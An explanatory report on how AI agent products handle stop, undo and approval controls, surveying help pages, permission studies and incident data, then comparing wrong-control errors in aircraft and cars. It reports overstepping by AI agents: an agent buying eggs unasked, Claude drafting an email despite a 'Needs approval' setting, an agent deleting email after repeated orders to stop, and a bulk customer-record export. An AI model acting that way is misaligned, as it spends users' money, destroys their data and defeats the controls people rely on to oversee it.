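# Standardizing stop, undo and approval controls in AI agents for lay users

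## The three controls and how agent products differ

Unlike a chatbot, which only answers with text, an AI agent carries out a task in several steps by acting on files, accounts, websites or devices. It can send an email, move a file or pay for a ticket. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work now do such tasks for lay users, meaning people with no professional background in software. These users need to be able to stop the agent, undo what it did, and approve or refuse what it is about to do. Each company builds these controls differently and gives them its own names. Standardizing them would give each control the same name and effect in every agent.

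### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose a user types, "Tidy my inbox and book me a trip to Lisbon for the second week of May, under $900." The language model at the core of the agent processes this and writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format for one action, such as searching the mailbox for newsletters more than a year old. The model only produces text, so ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out the action. The harness checks the tool call against the user's settings and then contacts the mail service. It passes the result, here a list of 340 newsletters, back to the model, which writes the next tool call, to archive them. The cycle repeats, perhaps a hundred times, until the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call.

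The model therefore picks the actions, but nothing happens to the inbox or the credit card until the harness passes on a tool call. This makes the harness the natural place for a control. It is conventional code, so if its rules forbid a kind of action, it blocks that action however the model words the request. An instruction to the model, such as "don't delete anything", is a weaker guarantee because the model will usually, but not always, follow it.

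The steps also differ in how much harm they can do. Searching the mailbox changes nothing, and the user can restore 340 archived newsletters. An email telling a hotel about a late arrival can't be recalled once it is sent, and buying a nonrefundable fare spends money the user may never get back.

### Before, during and after an action

Approval controls let users allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. Usually the user sees an approval prompt, such as "Pay $412 to the airline?" Users can also decide in advance with a standing rule that allows, forbids or requires a prompt for a whole kind of action. Most products bundle these rules into a few permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without asking.

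A stop control is whatever the user presses, types or says to halt an agent during a task. The user in the example might notice that letters from her landlord are disappearing along with the newsletters, and use it. Stopping the agent prevents further tool calls from running, but it does not bring back the letters that have already gone.

Undo, which engineers also call rollback, returns things to how they were before the agent acted. Moving the letters back to the inbox is a true undo. Purchasing the airline ticket may not be reversible, and the best the user can get then is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a cancellation with a partial refund.

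Approval, stop and undo act at different moments, so each covers for a failure of the one before. A user who approves too much can still stop the agent, and a user who stops it too late can still undo. But some actions happen too fast to stop and can't be undone. If an agent buys a nonrefundable ticket within two seconds of choosing it, only approval helps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood, and it bought a dozen and charged his card about $31. He had asked only for a search, so the purchase was a plain case of overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for.

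### Levels of autonomy

How often a user can step in depends on how much the agent does between human decisions. In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a scale that sorts agents by the role left to the user. At level 1, the user is an operator, who directs the work and makes the decisions. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who plans and carries out the task with the agent. At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads but asks for her preferences, for example between two Lisbon hotels. At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent consults her only about particular steps, such as payment. At level 5, the user is an observer, who watches the agent book the trip.

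One product can operate at several levels. An ordinary chat is level 1, while a long research job started from the same text box can run at levels 3 to 5. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may therefore not foresee which of their requests will set off actions in the world.

### What the AI Agent Index found

The Index examines 30 widely used agent products in depth, which Staufer and colleagues chose from 95 candidates. Each product could change things on a computer, make at least three tool calls in a row unaided and be used without software engineering expertise. Twelve were chat products, five were browser agents, which click and type on web pages, and 13 were business platforms, so much of the Index covers tools that a lay user would meet only at work. Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each product, using public documents, websites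 and demonstrations. They ran no experiments on the agents' behavior. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Twenty-three percent replied, and the companies behind four of the products sent substantive comments. The cutoff date was December 31, 2025.

Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The other six fit neither group. Three of the four without a documented stop are business platforms, and on platforms of this type the only option is sometimes to halt every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. These figures cover only what is documented. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues marked a field "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed an absence, so a product without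 a documented stop may still have a stop button. Entries such as the one for *ChatGPT Agent*, which records that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time, don't show how fast the stop works or whether a first-time user would find it.

Staufer and colleagues found browser agents the hardest to interrupt, placing them at levels 4 and 5, with limited opportunities to intervene partway through. Users cannot easily steer agents such as Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet between sending a request and getting the result, but this stronger finding covers only two of the five browser agents and five of the 30 products. The count of two depends on classification, since the AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use among the business products. Other browser agents, including OpenAI's Atlas and Opera Neon, had a "watch mode" in which the user oversees critical steps live.

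Approval varied just as much. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Comet did not ask for confirmation at such steps once the user had started it. The paper describes its autonomy and control category as covering autonomy levels, approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops. It mentions no field for undoing an agent's actions and gives no figure for undo.

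Parts of the Index are already out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work in July 2026, and Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* reported that Atlas would stop working on August 9. Atlas's browsing features moved into ChatGPT. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalled that automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes, whereas OpenAI described ChatGPT Work as able to stay with a project for hours.

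According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Cowork tasks now run on the company's servers and continue after the user closes the laptop. For tasks that people on individual plans started on their own computers before October 6, 2026, closing the app could end the session. Shutting the lid was a crude but familiar stop control, and it no longer works for new tasks.

### What the makers' help pages offer

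A lay user who wants to know how to stop an agent will probably check the maker's help pages. The table below compares seven ways of using Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer agents. Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and others also sell agents, so names and methods vary at least as much as the table shows.

The details about Cowork come from the getting-started page and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. Those about Anthropic's browser extension come from its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* covers outside accounts, such as email, that a user has connected, and its *ChatGPT Work and Codex* covers the newer agent. The names of the desktop settings come from OpenAI's *Permission modes* and a guide by the automation company Zapier.

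| Product | How to stop | Undo | Approval choices | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Advice to stop the task; no button named | None described; advice to keep backups | Modes: Manual, Auto, Skip. For each tool: Always allow, Needs approval, Always ask, Blocked | Anthropic, November 24, 2026 |
| Claude Cowork, scheduled tasks | Pause or delete the task on the "Scheduled" page | None described | A mode for each task, plus "Allow for all scheduled runs" | Anthropic, November 24, 2026 |
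| Claude in Chrome, classic side panel | None described | None described; permanent deletion prohibited | In Manual mode: Approve plan, Make changes | Anthropic, August 30, 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome, Cowork side panel | None described | None described; permanent deletion prohibited | In Manual mode: Allow all for this website, Allow this time only, Deny | Anthropic, August 30, 2026 |
| ChatGPT, connected apps | Disconnect the account to end future access | None described | Settings: Always ask, Allow read actions, Allow low-risk actions, Allow all actions. On the prompt: Deny, Allow once, Allow low-risk actions, Always allow | OpenAI, September 1, 2026 |
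| ChatGPT Work, web and mobile | No button named; users can "change direction" | None described | Approve or decline on screen | OpenAI, October 24, 2026 |
| ChatGPT Work, desktop app | No button named | None described | Ask for approval, Approve for me (also "Auto-review"), Full access | OpenAI, October 24, 2026; names of settings from OpenAI, undated, July 2026 or later |

The help pages go into far more detail about approval than about stopping. Anthropic advises Cowork users to stop a task immediately if something feels off, but doesn't name the control that does it. Both companies promise more on their promotional pages. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* page says users can "Redirect, or stop anytime," and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* said they could interrupt, take over the browser or stop a task at any point. The lack of instructions on a help page is weak evidence that a stop button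 is missing, because a button in plain view may not need any, but it more strongly suggests that someone in a hurry will get little help from the page.

No page in the table describes an undo control. The makers instead restrict what the agent can do in advance, to different degrees. Cowork asks for permission before it permanently deletes a file, but not when it works by clicking around the user's screen. Claude in Chrome may not permanently delete anything, whatever the user's settings, and according to the same guide it may not make purchases either. OpenAI lists purchases among the actions that may need additional review. Claude in Chrome would therefore refuse the request to book a trip to Lisbon, while OpenAI's agent might ask the user to approve it.

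The same label can mean different things in different products. "Always allow" appears in both companies' products. In Cowork's Auto mode, a tool with this setting runs without asking the user and without the automatic safety check applied to other tools, unless the company that built the connection has marked the tool as destructive. In Claude in Chrome, a user who chooses "Always allow actions on this site" will still get a prompt before the agent downloads a file or enters sensitive information. ChatGPT does not offer "Always allow" on its prompts for actions that need an additional safety review. A user who learned the phrase in one of these products would misunderstand it in the others. "Auto," "Auto-review" and "Approve for me," by contrast, are different names for roughly the same thing. All three hand routine decisions to an automatic reviewer, and the last two are the same setting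 in two menus of the same app.

The names also change over time. Anthropic renamed "Ask before acting" to "Manual" and "Act without asking" to "Skip." The older names made it clearer to a newcomer what would happen.

Approvals also vary in how long they last. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, written for administrators, explains that an approval for a website can hold for one turn, meaning the agent's work on a single message, or for the whole conversation. Tightening an app's permission in ChatGPT does not disconnect the app, which the user has to do in another menu. On the web and on phones, a person can start a ChatGPT Work task by speaking but has to approve its actions on the screen.

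### When the setting and the behavior differ

Help pages show what a company intends its settings to do, but Michael and Roesner (2026) tested the settings themselves in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. In late May and early June 2026, the two University of Washington researchers tested five agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They set up each agent on a clean system with a dedicated account, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a folder where the product allowed it, and asked for a task that this access should permit. They then repeated the task under every available setting, withdrew the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

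The clearest mismatch was in the Claude chatbot, which at the time had three settings for each tool: "Always allow," "Needs approval" and "Blocked." With "Needs approval" selected for email drafts, Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the product had tagged the action as requiring no approval. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, but the label misled users into expecting to be asked first. The only sure way to prevent this was to block the tool.

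By November 24, 2026, Anthropic had documented on its help page that in Auto mode a "Needs approval" tool runs without asking unless an automatic check flags the action as risky. Michael and Roesner previously had to find this behavior in a browser log. Auto is becoming the default on individual plans, but the old label remains, and a lay user who reads only "Needs approval" will still misunderstand it. Anthropic was also gradually introducing a fourth setting, "Always ask," for people who want to be asked every time, but choosing "Always allow" once, in a chat or on a phone, overrides it.

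Michael and Roesner also found no way within Cowork to take back permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but an old session in the history kept it and could be reopened. The only remedies they found were the operating system's own controls, where these existed, or removing the app. Cowork has since moved its sessions to the cloud, which may have changed this. Anthropic's two help pages on Cowork mention "connected" folders but don't explain how to disconnect one.

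OpenAI's products had different weaknesses. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permissions to set and opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode needed permission to do so. Codex had a clearly labeled automatic reviewer that was off by default, but users could turn it on only for all tools in a session at once. Michael and Roesner concluded that commercial agents tend toward two extremes, either a stream of prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely see or adjust. The researchers tested only five agents from two companies, on models that both companies have since replaced, and could not look inside the products.

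A slightly earlier and larger study, Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang's survey of 18 commercial web agents, had similar findings. They presented it in April 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the survey found that permission schemes were too coarse to separate one kind of action from another, and that options for withdrawing permission were deceptive or missing. Zhang and Wang also found that the authorization that takes effect in the system is broader than what users authorize in conversation, which describes the email draft well.

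### How many incidents involve these controls

Wang and colleagues collected 695 publicly reported incidents in which something went wrong between a person and a deployed AI agent. They drew on two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as they stood on June 17, 2026. They retrieved 979 of the 3,754 records by product name, tag and title, and removing duplicates left 950. They then read the press reports behind these and discarded 255 records that involved no real agent, no actual harm or no failure in the interaction itself.

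Two of the researchers then described what had gone wrong in a random 200 of the incidents and grouped the descriptions into types. They revised the scheme over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 failure modes. To test it, both coded the same 139 incidents separately. Their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the failure modes on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also marked each incident as low autonomy if the user was involved at every contribution the system made, or high autonomy if the system acted by itself between points of human involvement.

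Four of the 12 modes concern stopping and undoing.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | The user cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop the action before it takes effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | The user tries to stop or override the agent and does not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
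| No effective repair | Those affected cannot undo the action, correct it or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

The third row includes an agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw that kept deleting a user's email after she had repeatedly told it to stop. Approval has no row because the scheme has no separate mode for it. Missing approval steps fall under other modes. For example, "no timely intervention" includes a case in which a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records with no checkpoint between the request and the export.

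The four figures add up to 225, but that total counts some incidents more than once because an incident can belong to several modes. Not all of the incidents involve agents that handle tasks like email and travel. Wang and colleagues deliberately included simpler systems as a baseline, and 453 of the 695 incidents are low autonomy. The 81 cases of insufficient control include a smart speaker in Germany that began playing loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was away and could not silence it from his phone. Neighbors called the police, who went in and unplugged it. The high-autonomy column is more relevant to agents that act unattended. The difference between 54 and 6 in the second row fits the idea that when an agent acts fast and unattended, it leaves users too little time to stop it. Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about prevalence from this difference, partly because the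 record runs from 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy cases come mostly from the later years, so comparing incidents by autonomy also compares older systems with newer ones.

Above all, the counts show how often a failure reached the press and then one of two databases, not how often agents fail. This favors severe outcomes, consumer products and news in English. A user who loses a folder and tells nobody does not appear. The search also missed cases within the databases. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside, 23 qualified, which suggests that about 230 of the full set would. The databases also do not record whether a checkpoint existed or whether anyone could have reversed the outcome, so the researchers relied on press accounts of what the user could do. Calculating a risk from the 81 incidents would require the number of tasks people gave to agents over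 the same years, which neither database records.

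## Wrong-control errors in aircraft and cars

Aviation investigators know roughly how many aircraft of each design are in service, so they can compare accident rates between cockpits with different layouts. Agent incident databases lack such counts. The case for standard controls draws heavily on these aviation comparisons, especially for errors in which a person means to operate one control but operates another. Psychologists call this kind of error a slip. A pilot who means to raise the flaps when landing but raises the wheels instead already knows the procedure, so teaching it to him again would not help.

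### How a practiced movement misfires

Flaps are hinged panels on the wings that let an aircraft fly slowly, and pilots often raise them soon after touching down. A student pilot looks for the flap control and checks its label before moving it. After a few hundred landings, a pilot who decides to raise the flaps automatically reaches for the control's usual place without looking away from the runway.

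A reach like this leaves little time for correction. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) reviewed half a century of laboratory work on movement. People can adjust a slow movement at any point, but they prepare a fast one in advance and can't change it once it has started. The first thrust of an aimed movement lasts about 0.2 seconds, and corrections then follow roughly every half second. Kenneth Craik had people learn to push a lever against a stiff spring, then altered the spring between attempts. They took about 0.15 seconds to start adjusting, and another researcher doubted that they could react even that fast. Fitts concluded that people make skilled movements in units instead of steering them continuously by eye.

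Suppose the pilot now changes to an aircraft in which the landing gear switch is where the flap switch was in his old one. He means to move the flaps, and his hand makes the movement that was right in the old aircraft, so he notices nothing wrong until the wheels start to retract. This is negative transfer, in which a habit that works on one device causes an error on another. In *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (1947), which Fitts edited, Joseph Weitz pointed out that a pilot changing aircraft may find a control in a new position, or with a handle of a new shape and color, and that either change might interfere with his old habit. Agent products can also use the same label, such as "Always allow", for different effects.

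Time pressure makes the error more likely and harder to catch. A pilot with a few seconds to spare can look at the switch or feel its shape before moving it, but one who is running out of runway is likely to skip that check. Faster movements are also less accurate. Distraction takes away the attention the check needs. The experiments in Fitts's review measured how people aim and correct a movement, not how they choose between controls. Researchers studied that choice by asking pilots who had picked the wrong control about their errors.

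### What pilots told Fitts and Jones

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones of the Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio analyzed 460 errors that pilots had made in operating aircraft controls. They gathered the accounts through interviews and written reports, according to Walsh's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). Their request to pilots was open-ended. For a companion report on 270 errors in reading instruments, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (U.S. Air Force, 1947), they asked pilots to describe an error in detail.

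*Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper article of the period, breaks down the control errors by type. It credits an Air Force study without naming Fitts and Jones, but the types match theirs. Half the errors, which would be about 230 of the 460, were substitutions, in which the pilot operated the wrong control. In nearly a fifth, the pilot moved the right control too far, too little or too slowly, and in nearly another fifth he forgot to move it at all. In the rest, he moved a control the wrong way, moved it unintentionally or could not reach it. The engine power handles accounted for about one error in five. Confusing the flaps with the wheels came second, at one in eight.

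These are shares of the errors that pilots remembered and chose to report. Nobody counted the flights on which nothing went wrong, and pilots who died in crashes could not be interviewed. Fitts described the method as a way to identify problems, not as a carefully controlled experiment. The study did show that skill did not prevent control errors, since practically all pilots, however experienced, reported sometimes making them. The categories have also outlasted the cockpits of the time. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) describes a later study in which car users and computer users answered adapted versions of the questions. The two groups reported very similar control errors.

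A remedy for confusing the flap and landing gear controls already existed. During the war Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the same laboratory, investigated why well-trained pilots kept crashing B-17 bombers on landing. Walsh recounts that the bomber's flap and landing gear controls were nearly identical, sat side by side and were used one after the other. Pilots of the C-47 transport, where the two controls were farther apart and worked differently, did not make the error. Chapanis attached a small rubber-tired wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch, a technique called shape-coding. Walsh writes that the confusion virtually disappeared but gives no accident counts from before and after.

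Fitts reports that in laboratory tests, people recognized eleven knob shapes by touch with practically no errors, even when they wore gloves and held each knob for only a second or so. Color helps only when someone is looking at the control in adequate light, and people can distinguish fewer sizes than shapes.

Shape-coding addresses controls that are too similar within one cockpit. A pilot who has only flown a B-17 can still confuse two identical levers, so the B-17 crashes are poor evidence about whether differences between aircraft cause errors. Fitts and Jones's finding that half of the errors they studied were substitutions doesn't settle this either. Answering it requires a comparison between aircraft with conflicting layouts.

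### The Beech investigation

In 1980 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, reviewed every accident from 1975 through 1978 in which the pilot of a light aircraft had retracted the landing gear by mistake. Typically the pilot had just landed and meant to raise the flaps, but raised the wheels instead. Two Beech aircraft, the single-engine Bonanza and the twin-engine Baron, made up one quarter of the fleet but had most of the accidents, according to the summary of the NTSB's *Design-Induced Landing Gear Retraction Accidents*.

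The full investigation, reprinted in the AOPA Air Safety Foundation's *Safety Review* (1994), gives the underlying numbers. The last column below shows accidents per aircraft.

| Aircraft | In service, 1978 | Accidental gear retractions, 1975–1978 | Per 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beech Bonanza | 9,430 | 16 | 1.7 |
| Other single-engine aircraft with retractable gear | about 22,100 | 8 | 0.4 |
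| Beech Baron | 3,441 | 21 | 6.1 |
| Other light twin-engine aircraft | about 17,600 | 18 | 1.0 |

The Bonanza made up 30 percent of its category but had 67 percent of the accidents, and the Baron made up 16 percent of its category but had 54 percent. The counts are small, but the Baron had 21 accidents, compared with about six expected from its share of the fleet. Heavier use explains little of the difference. From 1982 through 1993, the average Baron flew about a fifth more than comparable aircraft (173 hours a year against 143), but its rate of accidental retractions in the 1970s was six times that of other light twins.

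The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-80-56 through -58* (1980) blamed four design features:

- The knobs for the flaps and landing gear were too similar to tell apart by feel.
- The two controls were in nonstandard places, the reverse of the arrangement in most other aircraft.
- A horizontal bar that carried the control wheel hid both switches and obstructed the pilot's reach.
- The gear switch had no guard or latch that the pilot had to move first.

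Not every model had all four. The investigators faulted the knob shapes only on Bonanzas built before 1963, so the Baron had the worst record even though its knobs were shape-coded. This suggests that different shapes are not enough to prevent errors when the pilot can't see the switch and reaches for it out of habit.

Comparisons with other aircraft partly separate the causes. The Cessna 210, which had the standard arrangement, had one such accident among 4,741 aircraft, about an eighth of the Bonanza's rate. The investigation put the difference at ten times, but it swapped the two Beech accident counts in that passage. The Piper Aztec had the same reversed arrangement as the Baron and a fleet of almost the same size, but it had only two accidents against the Baron's 21. Its gear control had a latch. A reversed layout therefore need not cause many accidents if something interrupts the wrong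 movement. However, the Aztec also lacked the Baron's horizontal bar, so the latch may not explain the whole difference.

The pilots' own accounts are better evidence that inconsistency itself contributed to the errors. Seventeen of the 21 Baron pilots admitted confusing the two controls, and seven blamed their familiarity with the opposite arrangement. Six of those seven had flown the Baron for 45 hours or less, although one of the six had 14,500 flying hours in total. The seventh had 700 hours in the Baron, so the old habit may persist for a long time, especially in someone who keeps flying both types of aircraft.

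The error also happened in an aircraft with standard control placement, when a pilot who had been flying a Bonanza retracted the gear of a Cessna 320. The conflict between the two layouts can explain this accident, but a poor Beech layout alone can't. The pilot urged regulators to make all manufacturers place important controls consistently, and asked them to imagine a Cadillac and a Lincoln with the brake and throttle in opposite positions.

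The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require the standard positions and a guard or latch on all new Bonanzas and Barons. It also recommended a guard for older aircraft with the reversed layout and a wheel-shaped knob for pre-1963 Bonanzas. None of this was technically hard, as the FAA had already fitted its own Barons with a spring-loaded guard in 1973, and the parts cost little. But the recommendations never became mandatory, according to the AOPA Air Safety Foundation, and Beech did not adopt the standard layout across its unpressurized Barons until 1984.

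### The cost of changing a layout

On August 11, 1993, a pilot landed a Baron in Little Rock, Arkansas, and reached for the flap handle as the aircraft slowed below 50 knots. The nose wheel folded at once, followed by the main wheels. He and his passenger were unhurt. He had flown 1,184 hours in Barons but less than two in this one, a 1984 model that his company had bought two days earlier. Its landing gear and flap handles were in the reverse of their positions in the older Barons he knew. The NTSB's *Aviation Accident Summary FTW93LA237* lists his "negative habit interference" as a factor. He said he might have moved the gear lever but did not remember doing so, as one would expect of a movement made without attention.

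The new layout was standard, so a pilot coming from most other makes would have found the flap handle where he expected it. This pilot erred because he knew the old layout so well. Knowing about a change is not always enough to prevent such errors. A magazine writer who test-flew a redesigned Baron praised its standard arrangement, but on his first takeoff he still reached for the propeller controls when he wanted to reduce engine power. In his account, which the AOPA Air Safety Foundation reprinted, he concluded that pilots need training when something changes.

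Neither case shows how common the problem was among pilots who switched. Keeping the old layout also carried a continuing risk, because aircraft stay in service for decades. In 2018 the pilot of an old Bonanza in Corona, California, reached for the flaps after landing and retracted the gear. The NTSB's *Aviation Accident Summary GAA18CA342* records that he had become used to aircraft with the flap switch on the other side. A new standard therefore creates a period when both layouts are in use and people who learned on one can make mistakes with the other. Software makers can shorten this period by updating every copy at once, but then all their experienced users face the change on the same day.

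Later accident figures don't show how much the redesign helped. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wrote that Baron pilots were nearly five times as likely as others to extend or retract the landing gear at the wrong time. From 1982 through 1993, such errors made up 29.4 percent of the Baron's landing accidents and 6.3 percent of those in comparable aircraft. But these figures are shares of accidents rather than accidents per aircraft, they combine old and new Barons, and they include pilots who forgot to lower the wheels.

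### What the car pedals leave unsolved

Drivers already have the consistency that the Cessna pilot wanted. In cars with ordinary pedals, the brake is to the left of the accelerator, whatever the make. Drivers still sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, which is called pedal misapplication. The resulting crashes show how many wrong-control errors can remain after everyone has adopted the same arrangement. They are not evidence that inconsistency causes errors, because the pedal order is already uniform.

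Schmidt and Young (2010), in *Cars gone wild*, searched more than a million North Carolina police accident reports from 1979 through 1995 and found 3,740 crashes clearly caused by pedal errors. They describe how a pedal error can escalate when the driver expects the car to stop and it moves instead. He presses harder on what he believes is the brake, which makes the car go even faster, and he may have only a few seconds to work out what is happening.

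Schmidt and Young's figures complicate the link with time pressure. They classed 84 percent of the crashes as unhurried and only 8 percent as hurried, with the driver distracted in the rest. Hurried braking would still be riskier if drivers brake in a hurry less than 8 percent of the time, but the police reports don't record ordinary braking, so this can't be checked from them. Schmidt and Young also use "slip" more narrowly, for a foot that slides off the brake, which happened in 2,766 of the crashes. The driver hit the wrong pedal outright in only 974, and these crashes are the closer parallel to reaching for the wrong switch.

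The driver's age also matters. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2012) compared drivers in pedal-error crashes with all licensed drivers in North Carolina. Drivers under 20 and drivers aged 85 and over each appeared about five times as often as their share of licenses would predict. Some of the youngest may not have formed a reliable habit yet, and the agency also points to declining brain function in old age, neither of which a uniform layout would fix.

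#### Do some pedal layouts cause more errors?

The order of the pedals is the same everywhere, but their height and spacing vary. In *Driver Brake and Accelerator Controls and Pedal Misapplication Rates in North Carolina*, a study for NHTSA, Collins, Evans and Hughes (2015) tested whether these differences affect the rate of pedal errors. They used crash records from 2004 through 2008 to calculate each passenger car model's rate of pedal errors per 100,000 registered vehicle-years. They chose the ten models with the highest rates, the ten with the lowest and 12 others of special interest. They then laser-scanned the space around the pedals in 101 cars of these 32 models and measured how the pedals responded to force.

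No single dimension correlated strongly with the error rate. Among the pedal measurements, the strongest correlations were with the accelerator's position and with stepover, the difference in height between the faces of the two pedals. Cars whose brake and accelerator felt alike underfoot did not have more errors. A statistical model that combined several dimensions accounted for a little under half of the variation in error rates (R² = 0.476). When the researchers added the average age and height of each car model's drivers, and the interactions of these with the dimensions, R² rose to 0.94.

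That second figure may owe much to overfitting, in which a model matches the accidents of one sample and fails on new cases. The researchers used stepwise regression, which tries many candidate variables, adds those that improve the fit and drops those that no longer contribute. For the regression model for vehicles, the candidates were 18 dimensions, the square of each, and the product and ratio of every pair, 342 in all. The researchers had error rates for at most 32 car models. Measuring three cars of each model did not triple the evidence, because all three shared one error rate. With so many candidates and so few outcomes, some candidates will track the error rates by chance, and stepwise regression tends to select those. In the extreme, a model with as many adjustable terms as outcomes can fit them perfectly even when every variable is random.

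The way R² rose to 0.94 adds to the suspicion. Adding driver age and height alone raised it only from 0.48 to 0.57. It rose much more once the procedure could also choose among combinations of age or height with each dimension. The apparent effect of stepover then reversed. In the first analysis, cars with a smaller stepover had more errors, while in the second, a larger stepover went with more errors among older drivers. Age may change which pedals suit a driver, but such unstable results are also typical of overfitted models.

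Collins and colleagues ran the procedure on three sets of random numbers and got an R² of no more than 0.115, so luck alone is unlikely to explain all of the 0.476. They report no such check for the model with driver traits, and they did not test either model on cars outside the sample. Choosing car models with extreme error rates also tends to make relationships look stronger than they are across all cars. The researchers warn against treating the result as a true predictive model.

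In their data, the Cadillac STS had 32.6 pedal-error crashes per 100,000 vehicle-years, while the Cadillac CTS, on the same platform, had 3.6. Their pedals may not be identical, but a ninefold difference also suggests that the two cars attracted different drivers or were used differently.

#### Sixteen thousand a year or fifteen a month?

Estimates of how often drivers make this error differ by a factor of almost 90. Gardner Web's *NHTSA Safety Advisory Targets "Pedal Error"* reported about 16,000 crashes a year in the United States, citing a study NHTSA commissioned. Lococo, Staplin and colleagues (2012), in *Pedal Application Errors*, estimated 15 a month, or 180 a year, and warned that this could be too low.

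Most of the gap arises because researchers used different sources. A search of news stories for the same project found 899 crashes in ten years, or between seven and eight a month. Police files from North Carolina alone contained 2,411 in five years, or about 40 a month. That is more than twice the supposed national total of 15 a month, which therefore can't be a realistic count of all such crashes. It probably reflects only those that reached the news and stayed in the archives. According to the law firm Shouse Law, the larger figure comes from scaling up police reports in which drivers admitted the error. North Carolina's data are consistent with this explanation, since the state has about 3 percent of the US population and dividing its 482 crashes a year by 0.03 gives roughly 16,000.

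Even that may be too low, since many minor crashes are never reported to the police and many drivers insist that they pressed the brake. In *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior Using Event Data Recorders*, Smith, Sherony and colleagues (2022) searched the data that cars had recorded just before crashes for unusually hard and sudden use of the accelerator, so they didn't have to rely on drivers' accounts. After weighting, they found signs of pedal error in 4.3 percent of crashes, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.2 percent. The recorders can't show what drivers intended, so some of these cases may have been deliberate acceleration.

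How cases are collected also affects what the crashes look like. *Pedal Misapplication Study* (Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues, 2023) examined 43 British cases that specialist investigators had studied in depth, and about 49 percent happened when the driver was first setting off. In Schmidt and Young's data, start-up cases in which drivers blamed the car made up only about 1 percent.

Since the order of the pedals is settled, carmakers have turned to barriers. One is an interlock that keeps the transmission in Park until the driver presses the brake, although it can't help once the car is moving. Toyota has a system that suppresses acceleration if it detects an obstacle when the driver presses the accelerator. Like the Aztec's latch, both are designed on the assumption that people will sometimes reach for the wrong control, and are meant to stop that error from taking effect.

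### Strong and weak evidence for standardizing

The strongest evidence for a standard comes from comparing accident rates, not just totals, among people doing the same task with different layouts. The Beech figures meet this test better than anything else here, though the aircraft differed in more than the position of two switches. The case for a standard is stronger because errors occurred in both directions, including a Bonanza pilot's error in a Cessna. If only Beech cockpits had misled pilots, Beech could have fixed its own design without a common standard.

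Pedal crashes fail the test, even at 16,000 a year, because the order of the pedals doesn't vary. Fitts and Jones's 460 reports show which controls pilots confused, but comparing the safety of different cockpits would also require the number of flights. The 695 agent incidents that Wang and colleagues collected have the same limitation. A comparison like the Beech one would need to count how often people press the wrong control in two different agents while doing the same task, and test whether people who learned on one agent make more errors on the other.

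## Mode confusion in aircraft, cars and agents

A mode error is an action that suits one state of a system but is taken while the system is in another. For example, someone may press all the right keys for a password, but the computer rejects it because Caps Lock is on. Pressing a car's accelerator instead of the brake is a different kind of error, because the driver has used the wrong control. The psychologist Donald Norman included mode errors in his 1981 classification of slips.

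Remedies for wrong-control errors do little to prevent mode errors. Pilots could recognize the B-17's landing gear lever by the small wheel Chapanis attached to it, but a lever's shape doesn't show what the lever will do if its effect changes with the system's mode. To avoid a mode error, a pilot has to know that the system has more than one mode and which one it is in. Users of AI agents face the same difficulty, because the same typed request can lead to an approval prompt or straight to an action, depending on the permission mode.

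### The crash near Strasbourg

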